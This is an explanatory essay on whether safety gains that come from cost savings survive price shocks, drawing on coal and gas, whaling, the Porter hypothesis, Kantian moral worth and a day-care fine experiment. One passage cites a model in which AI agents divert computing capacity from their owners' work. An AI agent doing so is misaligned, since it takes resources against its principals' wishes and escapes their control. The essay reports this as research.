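# How durable are safety gains that come as a side effect of saving money?

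## What it means for safety to be a side effect

Between 2005 and 2019, carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from American power plants fell by 32%, mainly because cheap natural gas led power companies to burn more gas and less coal. A gas-fired plant emits less than half as much CO2 as a coal-fired one for the same amount of electricity. In *Electric power sector CO2 emissions drop as generation mix shifts* (2021), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) attributed 65% of the fall to this switch. The EIA describes the move to gas as largely market driven.

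Harm often falls because the safer method happens to become the cheaper one. But prices, customers and governments change, so these gains may not last.

### Side-effect gains and intended gains

A fall in harm is a side-effect gain if the change that caused it was made for another reason, usually to save money or work better, and an intended gain if the change was made to reduce that harm, whether out of conviction, legal obligation or professional duty.

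Most real cases mix the two, including the power plants. *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors* (Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, 2018) attributes 92% of the 37% fall in US coal production between 2008 and 2016 to the falling price of gas relative to coal, and another 6% to environmental rules. The split depends on the baseline. Houser, Bordoff and Marsten, in a 2017 estimate discussed in that paper, measured the decline against older forecasts instead of actual output and attributed only 49% to cheap gas. The mix also varies by pollutant. Power plants now emit far less sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides than three decades ago. Part of that drop came from burning less coal, but by 2023 nearly 90% of coal capacity also had scrubbers or similar controls, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Owners fit scrubbers mainly because of clean-air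 rules.

Motives are hard to observe, and companies have every reason to claim good ones. A more useful test is whether the operator would still choose the safer option if it cost slightly more than the harmful one. Most power companies would not do so when choosing fuel. A comment in e-mc2.gr's *Coal Is Rising Along with Solar in the U.S. Power System* says operators will run coal if it becomes "a little bit cheaper". But they do install scrubbers, which cost money from the day they go in. The test doesn't distinguish conviction from fear of a fine, but it does separate gains that depend wholly on price from gains that have some other support.

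### Four ways an incentive can shift

An incentive shift is any change that makes the safer option less profitable. There are four main kinds:

- **Price reversal.** The benchmark price of US natural gas averaged 56% more in 2025 than in 2024, by EIA's figures, and coal-fired generation rose 13%.
- **Surge in demand.** In US metal mining, higher metal prices bring higher injury rates and more safety violations, as Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*.
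- **New paying customer.** Kerosene replaced sperm whale oil in lamps, and then makers of lubricants and margarine began buying whale oil, as Messinger and Trembath recount in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*.
- **Technology that keeps the saving and drops the safety.** The social network X lets advertisers keep their ads away from posts with unsuitable keywords, as it explains in *3rd-Party Brand Safety Measurement Is Now Live*, so an advertiser has less reason to want the posts removed.

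These shifts may not be permanent. US power-sector emissions were on track to fall again in 2026, according to Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use*.

The X example works only because the safety benefit is separable, meaning that someone can remove it and keep the cost saving that produced it. Advertisers wanted distance from ugly posts, and there turned out to be a cheaper way to provide it than taking the posts down. The lower carbon content of natural gas is not separable because it is a property of the fuel, so anyone who buys the gas for its low price also gets the lower emissions.

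In software, it is harder to judge whether the safety gain can be separated from the saving. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that alignment work (training AI systems to behave as people intend) can make models more useful as well as safer. But its authors conceded to a reader that a small change in how developers implement a technique could produce misaligned behaviour.

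### Three meanings of "durable"

People who disagree about whether a safety gain lasted sometimes mean different things by "lasted". They may mean that the safer method stayed in use, that harm per use (per strike, tonne, post or query) stayed low, or that total harm, which is harm per use multiplied by the number of uses, stayed low.

A safety gain can disappear even when the substitute that produced it stays in use, as happened with whales. Kerosene, gas and later electricity permanently replaced whale oil in lighting. Yet the sperm whale catch in the twentieth century peaked at about three times the nineteenth-century high, because new buyers had appeared and oil-powered ships could hunt in waters that sailing crews had rarely reached.

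Growth in use can do the same thing without any new customers. U.S. emissions from diesel and similar fuels rose 3% in 2025 because demand for freight grew faster than fuel economy improved, according to EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026). In the power sector that year, generation rose 3% and emissions rose 4%, so emissions per unit of electricity rose only about 1%, and most of the increase came from generating more electricity.

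A method can also stay in use while the harm per use gradually rises. An operator might skimp on maintenance, or start using the method in riskier places because of its good safety record.

### A rule for when operators switch back

The test about a small extra cost has a more exact form. An operator picks the safer method when

cost of safe method < cost of harmful method + *w*

where *w* is whatever law, norms and reputation add to the cost of doing harm. A norm here is a shared standard that people follow partly because they think it right or expect blame for breaking it. So *w* includes fines and lawsuits, lost customers, and the operator's own reluctance. The margin is the amount by which the safer option is cheaper once *w* is counted: harmful cost plus *w*, minus safe cost.

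Suppose the safe method costs 90 per unit, the harmful one costs 100, and *w* is zero. The operator chooses the safe method and saves 10 per unit. Then the cost of the safe method rises by 20%.

| Situation | Safe cost | Harmful cost | *w* | Margin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 100 | 0 | 10 | Safe |
| Safe method 20% dearer | 108 | 100 | 0 | −8 | Harmful |
| Same price rise, with *w* | 108 | 100 | 15 | 7 | Safe |

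The cost of the safe method can rise by about 11% before the operator switches back if *w* is zero, and by about 28% if *w* is 15. Even intended gains can be lost if the cost rises further or *w* shrinks. For example, if the safe method stays at 108 while enforcement weakens and *w* drops from 15 to 5, the margin is −3 and the operator switches back, although no price has changed.

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, offer a formal account of what goes into *w*. In their model a person decides whether to do something costly that benefits others. The person does it when

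*v·e* + *y* + *μR* > *c*

Here *c* is the personal cost of the act, and *v·e* is the person's own concern, which can depend on how much others stand to gain or lose. *y* is the incentive that a government or employer attaches to the act. The last term is reputation, where *R* is how much better people think of those who act than of those who do not, and *μ* is how much the person cares about that. If we take *c* to be the extra cost of the safe method, the left-hand side is *w*.

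Bénabou and Tirole's model suggests that *w* varies with how many others comply. In it, social pressure is usually weakest when complying and not complying are both common. When nearly everyone complies, the few who do not attract heavy stigma. If companies behave even somewhat like the individuals in the model, a price reversal that gave many operators a reason to stop complying at once would also reduce the stigma for each of them, so *w* would fall just when it was most needed.

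Writers on AI safety call the extra cost in this rule the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned rather than building an unaligned one, including developer time, computing power and lost performance. The AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. Companies and governments can be willing to pay the tax, which here means a larger *w*, or researchers can reduce it, which means a cheaper safe method.

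### Harm that falls on outsiders

The figure of 100 for the harmful method is what the operator pays, and it may leave out a good deal of harm to other people. An externality is a harm to someone other than the buyer or seller, so neither of them has a financial reason to prevent it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) gives the usual example of a factory owner who weighs the factory's costs and profits but not the health of people living near the smokestack.

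If making a unit the harmful way costs the operator 100 and does 30 of damage to the neighbours, its full cost is 130. If the cost of the safe method rises to 108, switching back saves the operator 8 per unit but leaves the operator and neighbours together 22 worse off.

Economists have proposed two main remedies. In 1920 Arthur Pigou suggested taxing polluters by the amount of harm they cause. That would set *w* at 30, and the operator would stay with the safe method until it cost 130. In 1960 Ronald Coase pointed out that the parties might bargain instead. The neighbours lose 30 from the switch and the operator gains 8, so both would be better off if the neighbours paid the operator between 8 and 30 to keep the safe method. But such bargains need clear property rights, low transaction costs and good information on both sides. Helbling notes that they are generally not feasible for shared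 goods like clean air, which nobody owns.

Many harms from AI fit the same description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a case in which AI agents divert computing capacity from the work their owners want. As useful capacity becomes scarce, its value rises, which gives the agents some reason to stop diverting it. Prices alone would produce this gain as a side effect. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, and each investor treats that risk as fixed when deciding how much AI capacity to install.

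A weaker version of the problem appears even when the harm falls on paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier's safety training helps all of them, but its fees capture only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little on safety. Competition tends to make the firms themselves spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

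### What holds a gain in place

Lock-in is whatever makes a gain hard to undo after its original cause is gone. It can come from law, scrapped equipment, accumulated know-how or contracts. The idea is familiar from climate research, where it usually explains why a bad situation persists. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) describes three types: in infrastructure and technology, in institutions, and in habits and behaviour.

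The infrastructure type arises because an existing plant only has to cover its running costs to stay in business, while a replacement also has to cover its construction. Coal plants can run for more than 50 years, and Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that getting owners to replace them early could take a carbon tax of up to $100 a ton.

They also call lock-in "normatively neutral", and the asymmetry can protect a safer method just as well. The operator in the earlier example faces a safe cost of 108 with *w* at zero. If the operator still has the old equipment, they switch back to it. If they have scrapped it, and rebuilding would add 12 per unit, the harmful method now costs 112 and they keep the safe one. This protection lasts only until the safe equipment wears out. The operator then has to buy new equipment for either method, so the comparison starts again.

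A law contributes to both *w*, through its penalties, and lock-in, because repealing it takes effort.

### Four views, and the facts that divide them

The self-interest view is that safety that saves money is the most durable kind, because operators maintain it without being forced. The fragility view is that safety that depends on an incentive ends when the incentive does. The offset view is that people use cheaper and safer methods more, which cancels some or all of the safety gain. The stepping-stone view is that these gains last if people use them to win binding rules while those rules are cheap to follow.

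Advocates of the stepping-stone view can point to coal. Legal Planet's *The Downward Political Spiral of a Declining Industry* (2016) describes how an industry in economic decline loses political influence, which makes further regulation easier. Messinger and Trembath similarly argue that effective limits on whaling came only once synthetic substitutes for whale oil were affordable.

The self-interest and fragility views differ on how often the safer method loses its cost advantage, and on whether operators then return to the harmful method or are prevented by lock-in. The offset view concerns total harm, so it could be true alongside any of the others. It depends on how much use grows for each fall in harm per use. The stepping-stone view depends on whether governments pass binding rules once the safer option is cheap, and whether those rules survive the next change in prices or government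 better than the original incentive would have.

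## The case that self-interest makes safety last

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith traced prosperity to the "uniform, constant, and uninterrupted effort of every man to better his condition". In the passage, which appears in Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith and the Uniform Quest for Betterment*, he says this effort is often strong enough to keep a country improving in spite of extravagant government and bad administration. People who hold the self-interest view make a similar claim about safety. Governments and moral opinions change, but people go on wanting to save money. Their argument has five premises:

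1. Safety that pays needs no inspector, because an operator who drops it loses money.
2. Every new purchase renews it.
3. It reaches people who do not care about the harm.
4. It improves with scale, because costs fall as producers gain experience.
5. Norms, by contrast, need constant upkeep, and one change of leadership can end them.

### Safety without inspectors

*Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) describes the Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker that faced closure for breaching its waste water permits. Robbins installed a system that purified and reused the water from its plating line. The system cost $220,000 and saved over $115,000 a year in water, chemicals, disposal and laboratory fees, so it paid for itself in about two years. The recycled water was also much cleaner than city water, which improved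 the plating and reduced rejects. These benefits give Robbins little reason to go back to discharging waste water, even if no one checks.

But savings like these can depend on the law more than they appear to. The research organisation INFORM studied 181 steps that 29 American chemical plants took to reduce waste. The most common motive was the cost of waste disposal, followed by environmental regulation. Disposal is expensive partly because the law forbids cheaper ways of getting rid of waste. Some of the disposal cost therefore belongs in *w*, the part of the switching rule that covers law, norms and reputation, and would fall if the law were relaxed.

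Operators may also behave well to keep their customers. Adam Smith observed that the Dutch were the most commercial nation in Europe and the most faithful to their word, and he attributed this to self-interest rather than national character. The claim that safer AI models sell better relies on the same mechanism. The mechanism works only for qualities that customers can see, and customers have little reason to pay for a benefit that goes to somebody else.

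The premise about renewal is weaker than it sounds, because buyers can switch methods at each purchase. In *Book I, Chapter X*, available from AdamSmithWorks, Smith expected people to crowd into any line of work that was clearly better than the rest and to desert any that was worse. Operators who choose a safer method for its price will likewise abandon it when it stops saving them money, so repeat purchases protect the safety gain only until then.

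### Reaching people who do not care

Climate writers rely heavily on the idea that people who don't care about safety will still adopt safety measures if they are cheap. *Beyond Force* (2023), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that climate solutions can work worldwide only if everyone can adopt them "with little or no extra cost or reduced performance".

In *Fast, Clean, & Cheap*, Shellenberger, Nordhaus and colleagues (2008) distinguish two ways to close the price gap between clean energy and fossil fuels. A government can tax or cap emissions, which makes clean energy cheaper relative to fossil fuels, or it can invest in the technology, which makes clean energy cheaper in absolute terms. A tax applies only in the country that passes it. The EIA expected China, India and the United States to build 850 or more coal plants between 2004 and 2012, and an American carbon price would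 not apply to the more than 550 of them planned for China. Investment that makes solar panels cheaper can lower their price in China as well.

Asafu-Adjaye, Blomqvist and colleagues (2015) extend the argument to wild land in *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*. They say people have mostly spared mountains, deserts and boreal forests because nobody has yet found an economic use for them, and that more intensive farming would add to the land nobody needs.

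Nature that is spared because no one has found a use for it can lose that protection when someone does. Whales lost a similar protection when margarine makers began buying their oil. Asafu-Adjaye and colleagues write that reducing humanity's need for land will not be enough, and that people must still campaign for wild nature because they value it.

Safer technology that is cheap over its lifetime may still be out of reach for buyers who cannot raise the money upfront. In *A New Strategy for Climate* (2021), the Oxford researchers Beinhocker and Farmer warn that many developing countries lack the capital for clean energy and could be left with uneconomic fossil-fuel plants instead.

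### Costs that fall with experience

A learning curve, or experience curve, describes how the cost of making something falls as producers make more of it. In the usual form, the cost per unit falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. With a 20% cut per doubling, the cost after *d* doublings is the starting cost multiplied by 0.8 to the power *d*.

Suppose a safe method starts at 120 per unit, the harmful method stays at 100, and *w* is zero.

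| Units made so far | Safe cost | Margin | Rise in safe cost that would erase the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | −20 | Already dearer |
| 2,000 | 96 | 4 | 4% |
| 4,000 | 76.8 | 23.2 | 30% |
| 8,000 | 61.4 | 38.6 | 63% |

The best argument for the self-interest view is probably that the safe product's price advantage grows as people buy more of it, so it would take a larger price shock to drive them back to the less safe one.

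Solar power fits the pattern well. According to Beinhocker and Farmer, it became 2,000 times cheaper between its first commercial use in 1958 and 2021, and its cost fell by 85% in the last ten of those years. Shellenberger and colleagues had put the cost of solar electricity at 25.8 cents per kilowatt-hour and that of coal at 4.8 cents. An 85% fall from 25.8 cents gives 3.9 cents, which is below the coal figure but leaves out the cost of storing power for the night.

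Beinhocker and Farmer report that fossil fuel costs have swung widely for 140 years without a lasting fall, and that coal costs about the same after inflation as it did in the late nineteenth century. Better mining and drilling have mostly offset the depletion of the easiest deposits. Neither coal nor gas gets steadily cheaper as production grows, so when American power companies replaced coal with gas, there was no reason to expect gas's cost advantage to keep growing. Solar panels do get cheaper as production grows, and US solar output grew in 2025 even as coal recovered.

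Not every safer technology gets cheaper. The cost of nuclear power, which emits no carbon, has risen since its first commercial use in 1957. Somebody also has to buy the first units at a loss, which governments arranged for solar. From 2004 Germany guaranteed solar owners a favourable price for the power they fed into the grid, and over the next six years the country accounted for more than half of the world's new panels. China then expanded its capacity roughly 680-fold between 2008 and 2020. The cost of panels fell 22-fold during these two expansions. Beinhocker and Farmer caution that this doesn't prove the expansions caused the fall, but they cite similar patterns in wartime aircraft and Cold War semiconductors.

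They also describe most such cost declines as "an accidental, unexpected side effect of the policies". So governments acted partly to reduce harm and low prices followed, the reverse of what happened with coal and gas. In the environmental group NRDC's *"A Manifesto for a New Environmentalism" Misses the Mark*, David Hawkins had made a related point against Nordhaus and Shellenberger, arguing that a declining legal cap on emissions would create the market for clean technology faster than any government-funded programme could by itself.

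### Norms and laws need upkeep

Supporters of the self-interest view can point to norms that new leadership discarded, as when the Pentagon dismantled its programme for reducing civilian harm. Their main example of a law that voters and industry gradually weaken is carbon pricing. Shellenberger and colleagues cite a 2006 poll in which 81% of Americans opposed higher electricity taxes to encourage conservation. They concluded that making solar competitive at the time would require a carbon price of about $220 a ton, and that a price that high would provoke a backlash.

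Later events partly supported them. France's yellow-vest protests of 2018 and 2019 followed an attempt to raise fuel taxes, even though over 78% of the French public saw the environment as a major concern. The European Union's carbon market survived, but lobbying left it with too many permits. Beinhocker and Farmer estimate that after 15 years it had made emissions 3.8% lower than they would otherwise have been.

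Still, some rules do last. The American markets in permits for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides cut emissions at a fraction of the expected cost, and most coal plants still have their scrubbers. Subsidies for clean technology are political decisions too, and a new government can cancel them as easily as a tax. But while repealing a carbon tax lowers *w* at once, producers keep what they have learned when a government ends a subsidy that has already moved their industry down its learning curve.

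Subsidies need not cost society much more than carbon taxes. The journalist Lydia DePillis reports that the energy economist Ryan Kellogg found carbon taxes were not meaningfully more efficient than subsidies or clean electricity standards at moving the power sector fully to wind and solar.

### Why was it not done already?

If a safer method saves money, profit-seeking companies should have adopted it before anyone asked them to. Economists often make this point with a joke that a $10 bill cannot be lying on the pavement, because somebody would already have picked it up. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) recounts that until about 1991, virtually all economists believed that making companies pollute less must reduce their profits.

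The Porter hypothesis, named after Harvard Business School professor Michael Porter, holds that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that offset part of the cost of compliance, or even more than all of it. If full offsets are common, a rule could push companies into safer methods that they would keep for profit even after the rule ended.

To answer the objection, Porter and van der Linde have to explain why companies leave money on the pavement. They give several reasons:

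- **Ignorance.** Companies that joined Green Lights, a voluntary EPA programme, received advice on efficient lighting. Nearly 80% of their lighting projects paid for themselves within two years, a return of roughly 50% a year, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining.
- **Split incentives.** The person who must make a change may not be the one who benefits. A plant manager might bear the disruption of a new process, for example, while the savings go to another department's budget.
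- **Poor coordination.** A company that switches early pays for the mistakes, and rivals that wait can undercut it in the meantime. A rule that binds all of them removes that advantage.

Learning curves offer another answer, which doesn't assume that anyone was foolish. Solar power was extremely expensive in 1958, so people who didn't buy it weren't missing a bargain. It became cheap only after decades of buyers had paid for the learning that lowered its price.

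### The evidence on Porter's claim

Porter and van der Linde rely mainly on case studies. Raytheon, for instance, had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this impossible, but the replacement lowered operating costs and improved average quality. Dow Chemical had to close its evaporation ponds and redesigned a process for $250,000. The redesign saved $2.4 million a year. In INFORM's study, only one of the 181 waste-reduction steps raised net costs.

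That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because INFORM counted steps that plants had chosen to take, and plants tend not to choose steps that lose money.

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such savings are special cases and tiny next to the cost of pollution control. They argued that with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms in the United States, it would be hard not to find a few that benefited. The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the exchange, *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, gives their 1992 figures as $102 billion spent on pollution control and less than $2 billion in offsetting savings. Officials at Dow and three other companies in Porter and van der Linde's examples also told Palmer, Oates and Portney that environmental protection was a significant net cost overall.

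Porter and van der Linde answer that forecasts of compliance costs usually turn out too high, because forecasters assume no innovation. Analysts had expected permits to emit sulphur dioxide to cost at least $300 a ton in the first phase of trading; actual prices were between $170 and $250. The lower prices show that companies innovate under pressure, but not that compliance saves them money, since a permit at $170 is still a cost.

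Researchers have since split the hypothesis into three versions. The weak version is that well-designed rules lead to innovation, and the strong version is that stricter rules raise productivity overall. The narrow version is that taxes and tradable permits produce more innovation than detailed commands do.

The weak version of the Porter hypothesis has the most support. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, examined 84 highly cited papers and found that researchers confirmed the weak version most often and rejected the strong and narrow versions far more than the weak one. Reviewers disagree about the narrow version. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, which covers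 1,035 publications from 1993 to 2025, reports consistent support for the narrow version and finds that whether the strong version holds depends on context.

*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) collected over 2,000 estimates of regulation's effect on productivity from 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for firms or industries.

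In *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, Benatti, Groiss and colleagues (2023) used data on nearly three million firms in six countries and found that a large tightening of environmental policy cut productivity growth at highly polluting firms by about a third on average over five years. But very large polluters gained after three years, and research subsidies eventually raised productivity at polluting firms. The slowdown might also fade after the five years the study covers. In *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, Mansouri and Tounsi (2026) found that environmental taxes raised productivity in developed economies but had little effect in developing ones.

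These results only modestly support the self-interest view. Raytheon would probably keep its new cleaning process if the ban ended. But the evidence does not show that compliance has become profitable for most firms, and if innovation only makes compliance cheaper, compliance still depends on the rule.

### What to expect from a price shock

Defenders of the view can grant most of this and reply that discovery takes time. Porter and van der Linde note that American and European companies adopted Japanese quality management methods decades after Japanese companies did, and only after Japanese competitors had beaten them badly. The defenders add that companies rarely forget a cheaper method once they find it. That is plausible for a chemical recipe or a panel design, which people can write down and copy, but less certain for skills that fade without practice.

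Anyone who holds the view should therefore expect four things when prices move against the safer method:

- **Small shocks change little.** Operators should stay with the safer method as long as it remains cheaper, even if nobody enforces anything.
- **Learning shortens reversals.** Take the safe method at 76.8 from the table, and suppose the price of the harmful one drops from 100 to 70. The margin is now −6.8. If the safe cost falls by 10% a year, which is about average for clean energy technologies according to Beinhocker and Farmer, it reaches 69.1 after a year and the safer method is cheaper again.
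- **Operators come back unprompted.** Those who did switch should return when the old prices do, without a new law or campaign.
- **Politics matters less than price.** After a change of government, gains that rest on cost should hold up better than gains that rest on penalties or norms.

It would count against the view that self-interest makes safety last if operators dropped a safer method while it was still cheaper, or kept using a harmful one after it had lost its price advantage. Neither gas nor coal has a learning curve, so we should expect coal use to rise when gas becomes more expensive. The evidence would count against the view if coal use didn't fall again once gas became cheap.

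## The case that such safety ends when the incentive does

American power companies burned more gas because it was cheap, and Robbins recycled its plating water because that saved money. Supporters of the fragility view argue that neither the power companies nor Robbins would have had much reason to continue if the savings had disappeared.

### Kant's shopkeeper

Philosophers usually start from an example in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A merchant charges everyone the same price, even a child. His customers get honest service, but Kant says this does not show that he acts on principle. A prudent merchant does not overcharge when trade is busy, because it would be bad for business.

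The words about brisk trade matter because, as Simmons (1989) points out in *Kant on Moral Worth*, the same shopkeeper may start cheating once she has cornered the market. Her motives are the same, but she no longer has competitors.

Kant writes in his preface that when people do the right thing for a reason other than its being right, their conformity to the moral law is "only contingent and precarious". He predicts that such motives will sometimes produce right actions but more often wrong ones, though some translations have only "often". Either version is an empirical claim, and he offers no evidence for it. It seems wrong about shopkeepers in competitive towns, who may charge fair prices for their whole careers.

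He sees the case for prudence. A liar may lose other people's trust, which could outweigh what the lie gained, so a prudent person might make a habit of keeping promises. But the prudent person has to consider the likely consequences each time, and will sometimes gain more by breaking the habit.

Kant was asking when an action deserves moral credit, but his point about reliability is also useful to someone who only wants fewer injuries or cleaner air.

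### Right by accident

The philosopher Barbara Herman developed that point in "On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty" (1981). *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* quotes her as granting that motives other than duty can produce right actions "with any degree of regularity desired". She objects that the actions come from a "fortuitous alignment of motives and circumstances".

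Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, retells Herman's best-known example. Someone who likes to be helpful sees an artist struggling with a painting outside a museum and helps. The same wish to help could have led them to assist a thief. Isserow thinks it unfair to assume that helpful people would help just anyone. Her concern is that the wish to help doesn't guarantee that they wouldn't.

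Herman's argument is stronger than Kant's prediction because a good track record does not refute it. American power-plant emissions fell while gas was cheap, so the fall by itself is weak evidence of what the owners would do if gas were expensive. An operator who cares only about cost and one who would pay extra to avoid harm will have identical records until the safer method becomes the more expensive one.

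### Benefits that hold when they don't pay

In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Philip Pettit gives a more exact account of what is missing. He separates a thin benefit, such as being told the truth, from a rich good, such as another person's honesty. To give someone the rich good, you must provide the thin benefit now and be disposed to provide it if circumstances were different, including if it were inconvenient or costly.

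Paul Hurley's review of *The Robust Demands of the Good* compares two people who tell the truth, one out of honesty and the other because it suits them. Both do the right thing, but the second could still deceive the listener whenever a lie would serve that person better.

In *Restating the claims*, a reply to his critics, Pettit explains why we should care about cases that may never arise. He says we are content to improve our odds against natural dangers, as vaccination does, but when a danger depends on someone else's choice we want security, meaning protection that holds even in unlikely cases. We are glad to have the law's protection, for example, even when the people around us wish us well.

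Pollution and workplace injuries depend largely on other people's choices. If a river is clean only because recycling water is currently cheaper than discharging it, the people downstream are probably safe for now but have little assurance that they will stay safe.

Hurley objects that if someone conditioned a stranger to do you favours, perhaps more reliably than your friends do, you might welcome the favours but you would not have gained a friend. This is much less of a problem for safety than for a theory of friendship, because the people downstream would be quite satisfied with a factory owner who had somehow become incapable of polluting. They need the protection to be robust, and law or scrapped equipment might provide that as well as conviction could.

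He also doubts that Pettit's reasoning gives people a motive to become robustly honest. It explains why I want you to be honest even when it doesn't benefit you, but I might do better by being honest only when it suits me, particularly if nobody finds out. Companies are in the same position, so their statements of principle are weak evidence of how they would behave under pressure.

Pettit's robustness also differs from durability, because he accepts that a disposition may not be very stable over time. For example, a manager might sincerely refuse to cut corners whatever the price of gas, and then retire.

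### How often does virtue pay?

David Vogel, a professor at Berkeley's business school, studied companies that do more for society than the law requires, such as Nike, which monitors conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Ikea, which forbids its Indian rug suppliers to employ children. In *The Revival of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Brookings, 2005), the first chapter of his book *The Market for Virtue*, he concludes that such behaviour is sustainable "only if virtue pays off".

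Vogel finds the business case for corporate responsibility strongest among companies that use their ethics to attract customers, staff or investors, and among famous global brands that activists have targeted. Most companies fit neither description. He calls responsibility a niche strategy, which usually makes business sense only if it costs little.

Writing for Reuters Events, he names responsible companies that had prospered, including Starbucks and Nike, and at least as many that had run into financial trouble, including Levi Strauss and the Body Shop. He says that for most companies most of the time, responsibility makes no difference to profits. Very few consumers will pay more for responsibly made products, and few companies have lost sales because customers disapproved of their conduct.

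This weakens the argument that safety is profitable, because if the reward for good behaviour is small, a small rise in its cost can cancel it. But a small reward isn't evidence that companies went back to worse practices, and Vogel thinks pressure from activists and customers led to real improvements. He also rejects the assumption that managers care only about profit. Some want their companies to serve public purposes, although competition limits how far they can go.

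Vogel's findings apply mainly to safety measures that profit a company by improving its reputation. Robbins saves money on its recycled water whether or not customers know about it. Vogel mentions that companies sometimes present measures they had planned anyway, such as using less energy, as social responsibility. Those measures may last longer than ones that depend on public approval.

### A fine for late parents

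The fragility view so far is only that an incentive stops working when it ends. But the incentive may also damage the existing norm, an effect economists call crowding out, so that people behave worse after it ends than they did before it began.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which provides the best-known evidence, reports a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children, and the contract mentioned no penalty.

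For four weeks the researchers counted late pick-ups. At the start of week five, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four were the control group. The fine was small next to the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and less than a babysitter earned in an hour. At the start of week 17 the six centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason.

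Averaging the figures that Gneezy and Rustichini report for each centre gives the following numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

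Lateness rose at every centre that introduced the fine. It stayed high after the fine ended, at least for the four weeks that the researchers kept counting.

In the popular explanation, parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them feel they were paying for her time. Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation is instead that, before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared something serious, such as the centre excluding their child. Parents took the fine to mean that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. They tested this over several weeks, saw no other reaction and came late more often. Cancelling the fine did not make them uncertain again.

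If the fine destroyed the parents' sense of obligation, then paying companies to be safe could weaken their commitment to safety. If the fine only corrected an exaggerated fear, the parents had been responding to an incentive all along, and the mistake was to set the fine too low. Gneezy and Rustichini think a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness.

Later researchers have questioned how general the result is. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price*, turned the study into a survey in which people recruited online read about a day-care centre and said how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness people predicted for themselves, and their answers returned to the starting level when the fines ended. The researchers found very little sign that fines crowded out social motives, though respondents did react to social pressure when the survey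 introduced it.

They acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment. Real parents took three or four weeks to learn how much lateness the centres would tolerate, and people answering questions about an imaginary centre cannot do that. Still, a finding from ten centres in one city is a weak basis for a general law about incentives and morals. Crowding out is possible, but we should not assume it whenever money is involved.

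Both studies support the more modest claim, since people in neither one kept up a better habit after the incentive had gone. The fine in Haifa never produced good behaviour, and the good behaviour in the survey stopped when the fine ended.

### What kerosene did not do for whales

Whales lost their protection even though kerosene kept its advantage in lamps, and the loss was enormous.

Sailing crews killed an estimated 300,000 sperm whales in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined. *Emptying the Oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) puts the number for the twentieth century at about 762,000. It puts that century's total for all large whales at nearly 2.9 million, including more than 2 million in the Southern Hemisphere.

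The largest share, about 874,000, were fin whales. Crews in rowing boats had mostly left fin whales alone, because they swim fast and tend to sink when they die. Whalers later caught them with steam-powered boats, killed them with explosive harpoons, and pumped the carcasses full of air to keep them afloat. Chemists had also learned to harden whale oil into a fat for margarine and soap.

Governments agreed on no international whaling limits in the decades when demand for lamp oil was falling. The first limits came in the 1930s and were weak. The Soviet fleet later hid roughly 180,000 kills from the International Whaling Commission, which sets the limits.

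In 1982 the Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Norway and Iceland later resumed it, and Japan left the Commission in 2019 to do the same, but the three countries have taken only a tiny fraction of the mid-century catch. The ban only partly explains the small catch, because by 1982 there were far fewer whales left to hunt and manufacturers had cheap substitutes for most whale products.

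A cheap substitute generally protects against harm only in the market where it competes. Defenders of the self-interest view can fairly reply that nobody went back to whale-oil lamps, but that example covers only the market for lighting.

### When institutions no longer need people

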